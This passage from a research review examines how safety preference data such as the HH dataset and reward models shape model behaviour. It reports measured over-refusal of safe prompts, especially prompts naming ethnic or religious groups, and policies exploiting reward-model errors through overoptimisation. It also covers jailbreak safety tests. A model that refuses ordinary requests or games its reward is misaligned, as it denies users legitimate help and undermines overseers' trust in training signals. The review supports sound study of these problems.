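*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) found this effect in tasks unrelated to harm. In a deliberately simple test, the researchers tried to make a model write more bold section headings. The model initially wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, whereas DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1. When they reversed the labels, the model wrote 1.1 headings,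 and when both answers had three, it wrote 6.1.

The effect was smaller for general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of responses from weaker models. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training. The score fell to 56.1 when the model was trained to imitate the better response in each pair, but rose to 64.5 when it was trained with DPO on the same pairs.

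In the headings test, the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, because training exaggerated the difference between the two answers well past anything a user would want. A model that learns to be less harmful in this way could start refusing ordinary requests.

The direction in which training pushes the model also depends on how the two responses differ. If the chosen reply is a refusal and the rejected one gives instructions for a robbery, training pushes the model towards refusing. But the chosen reply in HH is often nonsense, and training may then push the model towards failing to understand. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning tasks, where pairs from the same two models can differ enormously in content.

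Geng and colleagues found that the chosen response also has to be roughly as good as what the model already writes, and that above this level the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) puts more weight on the chosen response and argues that its quality limits what DPO can achieve. A current chatbot would probably refuse to help frame a homeless man, so both replies in that pair are far worse than its own. Training it to prefer one over the other probably wouldn't improve it. The same pair might still be useful for an older model without safety training.

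### What models learned from HH

Chehbouni and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because newer ones would already have had safety training, making it hard to tell what HH contributed. They trained three versions of each model. The first used only the helpful part of HH, and the second used all of it. For the third, they removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

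They then used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that may sound unsafe, such as a question about terminating a contract. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
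| GPT-2 large | All of HH | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 large | HH without identity terms | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All of HH | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HH without identity terms | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | All of HH | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | HH without identity terms | 59.3% | 21.4% |

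These results give the defence of HH some support. Few of the chosen harmless responses were acceptable, yet training on all of HH raised refusals of unsafe prompts from almost nothing to between 44% and 63%. The models refused unsafe prompts 28 to 37 percentage points more often than safe ones, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. When they were given toxic sentences to continue, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54–65% to 16–49%, depending on the model. In Bai and colleagues' earlier work with much larger models, workers similarly rated models trained on both parts of HH as much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful.

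But some of the refusals were probably failures to understand. When asked about terminating a contract, Pythia trained on all of HH apologised for not understanding the question, which the phrase count would treat as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on all of HH, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute this to the many chosen responses in which the model had failed. Such apologies are not toxic, so they could also explain part of the drop in toxicity.

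The experiment cannot show how much the comparisons contributed. Before DPO, each model learned to imitate the chosen responses in one pass over the data, and imitation alone could teach it to apologise. Geng and colleagues ran imitation and DPO separately, and doing the same with HH would better test whether "less harmful" labels are enough.

Refusal rates also varied between social groups. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on all of HH refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The rest of the wording was the same for every term, so the identity term must have made the difference.

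The likely cause is the prompts that workers wrote. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of HH, where the chosen responses are often refusals or failed answers, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. Better labels would not fix this, because a model could learn the association even if every worker had correctly marked the more harmful reply.

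Removing the prompts with identity terms took out only about 4% of the training examples. GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell by about 11 points and OPT's by about 5, while Pythia's rose slightly. Refusals of safe prompts that mentioned an identity term fell for nearly every term. But refusals of unsafe prompts also fell by 3 to 12 points in all three models. Chehbouni and colleagues meant the filtered dataset as a test of the cause, not as an improved dataset.

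They also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues, and about half mentioned that making a model safer can make it less helpful. The results for identity terms suggest that at least some of this loss comes from the data, since refusing an innocent question about Hispanic people makes a model less helpful without making it safer.

### Cleaning the labels

Liu and colleagues tried to repair HH and called the result CHH-RLHF. They ignored the original labels and asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. If at least three answers agreed, they kept the pair and used GPT-4's choice as the label, even when the worker had chosen the other response. They discarded two-two splits as vague. They also removed pairs that were toxic, contained an empty response or had two identical responses.

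In the harmless test set, GPT-4 agreed with the worker on 799 pairs and reversed the label on 485, or 38% of the pairs that remained, compared with 24% in the corresponding helpful set. Not all of these reversals are worker errors, because GPT-4 was told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the workers had judged harm alone. If one reply is nonsense and the other is useful but slightly risky, the worker and GPT-4 could disagree and both be right. This may have happened often, since nearly half of the chosen replies that Chehbouni and colleagues examined were failures.

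Liu and colleagues removed toxic pairs because they feared that favouring one toxic response over another would make models more toxic. Removing them prevents harmful responses from looking like approved ones. In the defenders' view, it also discards useful information, because the remaining pairs give a reward model little training in ranking two harmful responses.

With DPO on the cleaned data, the average score on harmless test prompts rose from −10.3 to −9.5 for Pythia 2.8B and from −9.7 to −8.9 for LLaMA 7B. The scores came from another reward model, Starling-34B, which Liu and colleagues chose because it matched human ratings reasonably well.

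However, this is weak evidence that removing harmful choices makes a model safer. The training set had about 76,000 pairs, less than half of HH, and only 634 of them (0.8%) were toxic. The toxic share was also 0.8% in the helpful test set but 39% in the harmless one, so the training set probably contained few red-teaming conversations to begin with. Most of the cleaning was reversing 20,938 labels, which may have caused the improvement.

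A more controlled comparison keeps the pairs fixed and changes only the labelling method. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a method that starts by judging each response on its own. A language model classifies features of each prompt and response, written rules turn these features into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which response is preferred. Anyone can then trace a label back to the features and rules behind it.

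Across five training runs with 465 pairs, models trained on these labels refused about 3 percentage points fewer benign requests than models trained on the same pairs labelled by a variant of the method. The difference in refusals of toxic requests was too small to detect. The benign result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that the labelling procedure can affect needless refusals even when the responses stay the same. The recorded steps make a label easier to check, though the language model can still misclassify a response.

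## How a reward model comes to score harmful content highly

Faults in a preference dataset cause harm through the scores that a reward model learns from it. A harmful response can score highly relative to another response to the same prompt, such as a refusal, or relative to harmless responses in general, including responses to other prompts.

Bradley–Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it controls their scores relative to each other but sets no zero point for harm. A plan for robbing a bank can score lower than a refusal to the same request and still score higher than a good soup recipe.

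Reward scores mean even less when compared across models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same question and the same one-token answers (a token is a word or part of one). The average score was about −30 for one model and 17 for another, so a score of zero would be far above average for the first and far below average for the second.

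It is a more serious fault when a reward model scores a harmful response above a harmless one to the same prompt, since policy optimisation will then push the policy towards the harmful response. This can happen because every response the raters saw was harmful, because raters applied different criteria, because the reward model memorised labelling errors, or because it learned surface features that are only loosely correlated with harm. All of these problems can affect one reward model at once.

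### Every option was harmful

When both responses in a pair are harmful, the reward model can learn how they compare with a harmless response only from other pairs.

A very simple reward model might add up points for two features, a polite tone and a refusal. If both replies in every training pair give harmful instructions, one politely and one with insults, and raters always choose the polite one, training might give politeness 2 points. It would give refusal no points, because no reply in the data refused. The model would then score polite instructions for a robbery at 2 and a curt refusal at 0, even though the raters made no mistakes and the model fits every label.

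Pairs in which a curt refusal beats polite instructions would fix this by raising the points for refusal above 2, so the damage depends on what else the dataset contains. In HH's harmlessness data, 43.7% of the chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues examined were harmful, but many others were refusals or failed answers that a model could learn from.

The best objection to this explanation also comes from HH. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on only the harmless part of HH, which contains those harmful choices. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response, with one safe and one harmful response to each. The harmful response scored higher for only 3.7% of the prompts. Training on thousands of pairs in which a harmful response was preferred evidently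 did not stop the model from usually scoring safe responses above harmful ones.

Still, a safe response to a jailbreak is usually a refusal, which is easy to tell apart from an answer. The test shows little about how a model scores two replies that both answer the question, such as a careful and a reckless reply about drug doses. Pairs with two harmful replies are more likely to mislead a model in those cases, because it can't simply reward the refusal.

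### Raters applied different criteria

A reward model receives a prompt and a response, but not who the rater was or what instructions they followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context. They proved that when a reward model is trained on comparisons from different hidden contexts, its scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the average chance that a rater picks it over another response.

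A reward model can score harmful content highly because of how the Bradley–Terry loss fits scores to votes. At the best-fitting scores, a response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. Predicted wins increase with the score, so a response that won more often must have a higher score, regardless of who voted for it or why.

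The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that there is always exactly one solution.

Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful. Response X refuses, Y partly complies and Z fully complies. Sixty per cent of raters put safety first and rank them X, Y, Z. The other 40% dislike refusals but think full compliance goes too far, so they rank them Y, Z, X. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the results are as follows, with the score of X set to zero:

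| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (refuses) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Y (partly complies) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Z (fully complies) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most raters rank X first, and X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40. But Y gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to Z. The scores imply that 58% of raters would choose Y over X, when only 40% do. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce all three results, so training produces a compromise, and a policy trained on these scores would lean towards partial compliance.

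The winner also depends on which pairs the developers collect. If raters only compared X with Y, X would lead by 0.41. X would also lead if raters compared Y with Z less than a third as often as each of the other two pairs. A dataset with one pair per prompt is far from the equal comparisons that the proof assumes, so the Borda count is better read as a tendency than as an exact prediction.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the refusal (X) would get the top score if just over a third of the safety-first raters falsely said that full compliance (Z) was better than Y.

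The Borda count's choice of Y could be defended as a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks Y last and 40% of raters rank X last. Whether that is right depends on how strongly each group feels, which comparisons do not record. Suppose raters scored each response from 0 to 10. If the majority gave X, Y and Z 10, 1 and 0, and the minority gave them 8, 10 and 9, the average would be 9.2 for X and 4.6 for Y. If the majority gave them 10, 9 and 0, and the minority 0, 10 and 1, the averages would be 6 for X and 9.4 for Y. The votes are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

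Pooling raters' judgements does much less harm when their disagreement is just noise. If their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects judgements of some responses more than others, for example when raters disagree about refusals but agree that a reply is well written.

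### Two criteria in one dataset

HH deliberately mixes comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harm, and a reward model trained on both gets no label for which criterion the worker used. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared reward models trained on each part separately and on both together. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful response scored higher, and the share of ordinary HH test pairs for which the more helpful response scored higher. The last four rows are for versions of their remedy, distributional preference learning.

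| Training data | Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | More helpful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless part | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

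The standard model trained on both parts of the data scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. This can happen without any labelling errors, because an answer to a harmful request is usually more helpful than a refusal, and the model learned to reward helpfulness from half of the data.

This experiment is consistent with the Borda result but is only a weak test of it, because almost any way of blending the two parts would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. A synthetic problem in which the researchers knew the true utilities was a better test. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility. HH is also easy to repair, since developers know which part each pair came from and could train two reward models. Repair is harder when raters read the same instruction differently without saying so, as the psychiatrists did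 in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

Distributional preference learning is meant for that case. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance of preferring A is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it is 64%. The model can therefore account for a divided vote by widening the curves, where a standard reward model could only move the two scores closer together. The categorical version does the same with probabilities for a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

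Wide score distributions can be a sign that the preference data mixes criteria nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the model that predicts a mean and variance for each response, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

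To make use of the width, they scored each response by the first percentile of its range, a risk-averse rule that gives lower scores to responses on which the data conflict. With the categorical version, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts where the harmful response scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing helpfulness. Without the risk-averse rule, both distributional versions did worse than the standard model. These figures describe scores, not the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

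The risk-averse rule works when raters disagree about the harmful response, but they may disagree about the refusal instead. In the X, Y, Z example, 60% of raters think X, the refusal, is the best response and 40% think it is the worst. A categorical model that fits those votes exactly must give X a 60% chance of scoring above both other responses and a 40% chance of scoring below both. X then has the lowest first-percentile score of the three, so the rule would rank the refusal below full compliance. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to read the responses with wide score ranges, and this example suggests doing so before choosing how to penalise them.

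### The model memorised labelling errors

Some labels are mistakes, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. A large enough reward model trained on the same data enough times can learn these individual mistakes. If a rater marked a harmful response as fine by accident, the model may then score that response and similar ones highly.

Two methods try to prevent this. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SelectiveRM, which leaves out suspicious labels. An overlapping team then developed *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps every label but corrects for the chance that it is wrong. Both teams took datasets that rate each response on its own, turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, and flipped some of the training labels but not the test labels. The dataset closest to toxicity was PKU-SafeRLHF, where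 the label depends on how severe the harm is.

SelectiveRM treats a label as suspicious if it conflicts with the model's predictions for responses with similar meanings. If one insulting reply is labelled "harmless" while the model rates twenty similar replies harmful, the label is probably a mistake. The method pairs labels with predictions to minimize the total mismatch, which rises with the difference in meaning and with the disagreement between label and prediction. It can leave some labels unpaired, and it excludes these from training. The share it excludes matches an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong.

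In the main test, Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in the true labels that the scores explain. Using SelectiveRM instead of ordinary training raised R² from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback (rated by GPT-4), and from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer (rated for helpfulness by humans).

CleanRM starts from a small set of labels known to be right, 5% of the training data in the main test, and uses it to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. Suppose a label has a 20% chance of being flipped in either direction. Ordinary training on a "harmless" label uses the loss for the answer "harmless". CleanRM uses 4/3 of that loss minus 1/3 of the loss for the answer "harmful". If a response really is harmless, its label is right 80% of the time. The loss for "harmless" then has an average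 weight of 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, and the loss for "harmful" has an average weight of −0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0, so the label errors cancel out on average.

The CleanRM tests used more realistic errors, which were more likely for some responses than for others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² was 0.652 with ordinary training, 0.769 with SelectiveRM and 0.803 with CleanRM. On HelpSteer, ordinary training scored −0.187, which is worse than predicting the average for every response, and CleanRM scored 0.343. When Pan and colleagues varied the error rate on PKU-SafeRLHF from 5% to 20%, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.80.

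Both teams also trained policies with GRPO on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and tested them on three sets of jailbreak prompts. A language model judged whether each response was safe:

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 72.7% | 21.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelectiveRM | 74.5% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SelectiveRM | 72.7% | 43.2% | 66.1% |
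| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |

Policies based on Llama models improved too. In the sample conversations, policies trained with the ordinary reward model complied when a prompt told them to play a character without morals, while the policy trained with the better reward model refused. These results support the claim that wrong labels can make a policy less safe. But the judge was instructed to count any refusal as safe, and we can't tell from jailbreak prompts whether the policies also began to refuse innocent requests.

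It is less clear how much memorised errors matter in ordinary RLHF. Both methods learn from labels on single responses, and the CleanRM paper leaves preference pairs to future work. Developers also usually train on preference pairs only once, whereas these reward models could go over their data up to 600 times, with early stopping, and memorisation is much easier with hundreds of passes.

In SelectiveRM, the researchers used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of HH's labels as possible errors, compared with 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The 39% probably overstates how often workers chose wrongly. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 samples in HH, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so they seem to have labelled each response separately, marking chosen responses as good and rejected ones as bad. Treating relative labels as absolute in this way produces conflicts even when workers made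 every comparison correctly.

A deeper objection is that these methods need a right answer. The researchers had one because they introduced the errors themselves. When the target is contested, a label that conflicts with its neighbours may come from a rater with a different standard. If a method treated the 40% of raters who rank X last as mistaken, it would put the refusal on top. The developers might welcome that result, but they would be choosing whose standard counts rather than removing noise.

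The SelectiveRM paper acknowledges that errors that follow a pattern are also hard to catch. A judge that calls comments toxic because they contain the word "you", as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Yue and Vance's study, gives similar comments the same wrong label, so the wrong labels make one another look correct.

### The model learned surface features

A reward model may learn the wrong thing even from correct labels. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the model uses a feature that predicts raters' choices, whether or not the raters cared about that feature. If rejected replies often contain slurs, the model can reduce the loss by scoring replies with slurs lower. It may then give too low a score to a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it, and too high a score to a demeaning reply in polite language.

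Christian and colleagues asked reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. In a small reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, the highest-scoring answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest-scoring answers included slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape and murder, but also "blacks". Another reward model from the same developer, built on Llama 3.2, gave "freedom" its highest score. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, along with "homosexuals".

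A developer would want a reward model to give low scores to words about violence, but not to groups of people. Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for groups come from training data in which identity groups appear too often in unsafe or rejected examples. Chehbouni and colleagues' models refused innocent questions more often when the questions mentioned certain groups, probably because the models had learned a similar association from HH.

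They then compared the scores with 1.8 million votes on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 203rd among more than 7,000 items in the human ranking, but its average rank across the ten reward models was 6,591. The models also matched people less well at the bottom of the scale, with a rank correlation of 0.08 for the 100 items that people ranked lowest, compared with 0.19 for the 100 they ranked highest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

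Poor discrimination among low-scoring responses is a particular problem for toxicity, where the reward model has to tell bad responses from worse ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes partly from asking raters which response is better rather than which is worse. If so, the problem should be smaller with HH's red-teaming data, since its workers picked the more harmful reply.

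When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones, so the models were not simply matching words against a list of good and bad ones. One-word answers are unlike the full replies on which reward models train, and naming a group of people is an odd answer to either question. EloEverything's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. The low scores for identity terms are therefore a reason to look for the same bias in full replies, but they do not show how large it would be there.

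Explanations of hate speech are a useful test case because an accurate explanation often has to mention something offensive. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) had four language models explain why posts were or were not offensive. Each model explained each post three times, first from the post alone, then with a human label saying whether the post was offensive, and finally with that label plus the group the post targeted and the stereotype it relied on. This produced 370,788 explanations of 30,899 posts.

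ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored the third explanation above the second only 28% of the time, and another reward model, URM, did so 23% of the time, although the researchers had expected the fullest explanations to score best. Both models are among the ten that Christian and colleagues studied. Explanations tended to score higher when automatic detectors rated them inoffensive and lower when they were negative in tone. Sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average.

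A plausible cause is that the reward models rely on surface features, since an explanation that names a stereotype sounds more offensive even when it exposes the stereotype. Training with such a reward model would teach a policy to say vaguely that a post is hurtful without explaining why.

The weak point is the assumption that the fullest explanation is the best. Vecchi and colleagues tested it by having crowdworkers rank the three explanations for 200 posts. For offensive posts, people preferred the third explanation to the second 59% of the time. They put all three in the expected order only 21% of the time, compared with about 17% for random ranking. The researchers also discarded many rankings for poor quality. People therefore preferred fuller explanations only slightly, although their 59% is well above the two reward models' 23% and 28%.

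HARM, the remedy, has the same weakness. It is a reward model that reweights ArmoRM's separate scores for qualities such as coherence and complexity. The researchers assumed that the third explanation above was better than the second and trained HARM on pairs ordered that way. As a result, it scored the third higher 79% of the time, favouring it more consistently than people do.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness inside the model

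A refusal has surface features too, and a reward model can learn to recognise one without learning when it is appropriate. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH, using only the helpful part, only the harmless part, or both. They started from six base models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and repeated each run three times. These are some of their average results on a standard benchmark, where guessing would give 50%:

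| Training data | Refusal scored above a dangerous answer | Refusal scored above an offensive answer | Answer scored above a refusal for safe prompts that sound unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 0.2% | 18.7% | 91.4% |
| Harmless part | 95.8% | 99.0% | 5.8% |
| Both | 41.6% | 87.0% | 63.9% |

The models trained on the harmless part did extremely well in every column except the last. They scored refusals above answers almost regardless of the request, which suggests that they had learned to recognise refusals rather than harm. This makes the 3.7% that Siththaranjan and colleagues found with the same data less reassuring, because a model that always rewards refusals would do well on their jailbreak test. The models trained on the helpful part almost always scored a dangerous answer above a refusal.

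Models trained on both parts scored the harmful answer higher in 58% of the dangerous pairs but only 13% of the offensive ones. This may be because offensive answers contain telltale words, while dangerous instructions can read like any other helpful reply. But the prompts in the two sets also differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

Tanwar and Anatasova then looked for the neurons, a model's computing units, that were most active on helpful or harmless data. About half of these neurons were the same for both objectives, compared with 30% for a random selection spread across the layers in the same way. In the models trained on both parts, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most about one point.

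The researchers tested what the shared neurons did by replacing their activity in a combined model with activity copied from a model trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness. On harmlessness tasks, the two replacements tended to change accuracy in opposite directions. Their average agreement was −0.5 on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the average agreement was close to zero, so the evidence for a conflict comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

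These results suggest that the two objectives compete for some of the same neurons, which would help explain why the combined models are worse at recognising dangerous answers than models trained on harmlessness alone. But the combined models also had to fit conflicting labels with a single score, which would cause a trade-off even if the objectives used separate neurons. Larger models may have room to represent the two objectives more separately, but they would still have to combine them into one score.

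## What policy optimisation does with the reward model's errors

A wrong score does damage only when training acts on it. Policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the KL penalty limits how much more likely they become. For an ideal training run, a short formula gives the resulting policy, so we can calculate the effect of a particular error.

### The best policy for a given reward

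For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all possible responses y, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Now define another policy, π*, by multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

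Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we put that into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*.

By the same formula, training multiplies the odds of response A against response B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so we can't compare a β of 0.001 in one project with a β of 0.1 in another unless we know how widely the rewards are spread in each.

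In the earlier example of a harmful prompt, raters disagreed about how to rank a refusal (X), partial compliance (Y) and full compliance (Z). Bradley–Terry training scored these responses 0, 0.31 and −1.24, although 60% of raters ranked the refusal first. Suppose the starting model refuses 70% of the time, partly complies 20% and fully complies 10%.

With β at 1, the probabilities of X, Y and Z are multiplied by 1, 1.36 and 0.29. Dividing by the total then gives about 27% for Y, up from 20%, while X stays at about 70% and Z falls to about 3%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for Y is about 22, so Y rises to about 86%, while X falls to 14% and Z to almost zero. The policy writes X and Y equally often when β is about 0.25.

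The reward model's scores imply that only 58% of raters would choose Y over X, but with β at 0.1 the policy writes Y about six times as often as X. Strong optimisation turns a small difference in scores into the policy's usual behaviour. In this example, the scores also ranked the two in the wrong order, since most raters preferred X.

### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the end of a perfect training run. Real runs can stop well short of it, which may be an advantage if the reward is wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) measured this shortfall in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a small version of GPT-2 and a known reward, a classifier that measured how positive a text was. They estimated the best possible policy by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations,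 the policy's reward was still well below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

The formula also only reweights responses that the starting model can already produce. A response with zero probability stays at zero, but a very rare one can become common. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.4 multiplies a response's odds by about 1.2 million. In practice, PPO and GRPO learn from responses that the policy writes during training, so they may never see a response that it writes once in a million attempts. They can also change the probability of responses they never sampled, because training a neural network to write one response more often usually makes similar responses more likely too.

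*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as in the derivation above, and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry model. The normalising term Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. If DPO fitted the votes on responses X, Y and Z as well as any single set of scores can, it would produce the same 27% and 86%.

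PPO and GRPO use the reward model to score fresh responses, including kinds missing from its training data, so the policy can find and exploit the reward model's mistakes on them. DPO trains on fixed pairs, and its mistakes on responses outside those pairs depend on how the policy generalises. The KL penalty also works less directly in DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it enters only through the comparison with the starting model. When every rater agrees on a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the chosen response, whatever the value of β.

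### Three meanings of amplification

The claim that RLHF amplifies harm may mean that the policy produces more harmful outputs, that the reward misses a larger share of the remaining harm, or that each harmful output is worse. These can move in different directions, as the X, Y, Z example shows. We count both kinds of compliance as harmful, and give partial compliance a severity of 4 and full compliance a severity of 10. The reward misses the harm in Y, meaning that it scores Y above the refusal, but it catches the harm in Z.

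| | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (refuses) | 70% | 69.9% | 13.6% |
| Y (partly complies) | 20% | 27.2% | 86.4% |
| Z (fully complies) | 10% | 2.9% | Almost 0% |
| Harmful outputs (Y and Z) | 30% | 30.1% | 86.4% |
| Share of harmful outputs that the reward misses | 67% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Average severity of a harmful output | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

With β at 1, the policy produces about as many harmful outputs as the starting model. The reward misses 90% of them instead of 67%, but they are milder on average. The result can therefore be accurately described as amplification, no change or an improvement, depending on the measure. The share of harmful outputs multiplied by their average severity falls from 1.8 for the starting model to 1.4 with β at 1, but rises to 3.5 with β at 0.1, where optimisation is stronger.

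The share of harmful outputs that the reward model misses can rise even as training reduces harm. If the reward model catches nine out of ten harmful outputs and training eliminates all nine, the missed share rises from 10% to 100%, even though 90% of the harmful outputs are gone. The same reward model can no longer help find the rest.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In the extreme case, the reward is wrong about everything. Ziegler and colleagues produced such a reward by accident while training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy style. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have led to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL term, so the policy kept writing natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the sign reversed, the lowest-rated text earned the highest reward,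 and the model ended up producing only sexually explicit continuations, as *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* describes. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem after it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run.

The labels in this accident were correct, and a reward model that had learned them accurately made the outcome worse. Reversing the scores in the X, Y, Z example while keeping β at 0.1 raises full compliance from 10% to 99.997%. Ordinary reward models rank most responses correctly and some incorrectly, so their effect on a policy lies between that of a reversed reward and that of a perfect one.

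### How optimisation turns from useful to harmful

A reward model can score a policy's early responses accurately but misjudge those the policy writes later in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of this overoptimisation. Asking people to rate outputs throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the outputs improved.

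The proxy's score kept rising as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it had. Gains are largest at the start. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. In terms of the KL divergence itself, the policy loses everything it gained once it has moved about 7.4 times as far as it had at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

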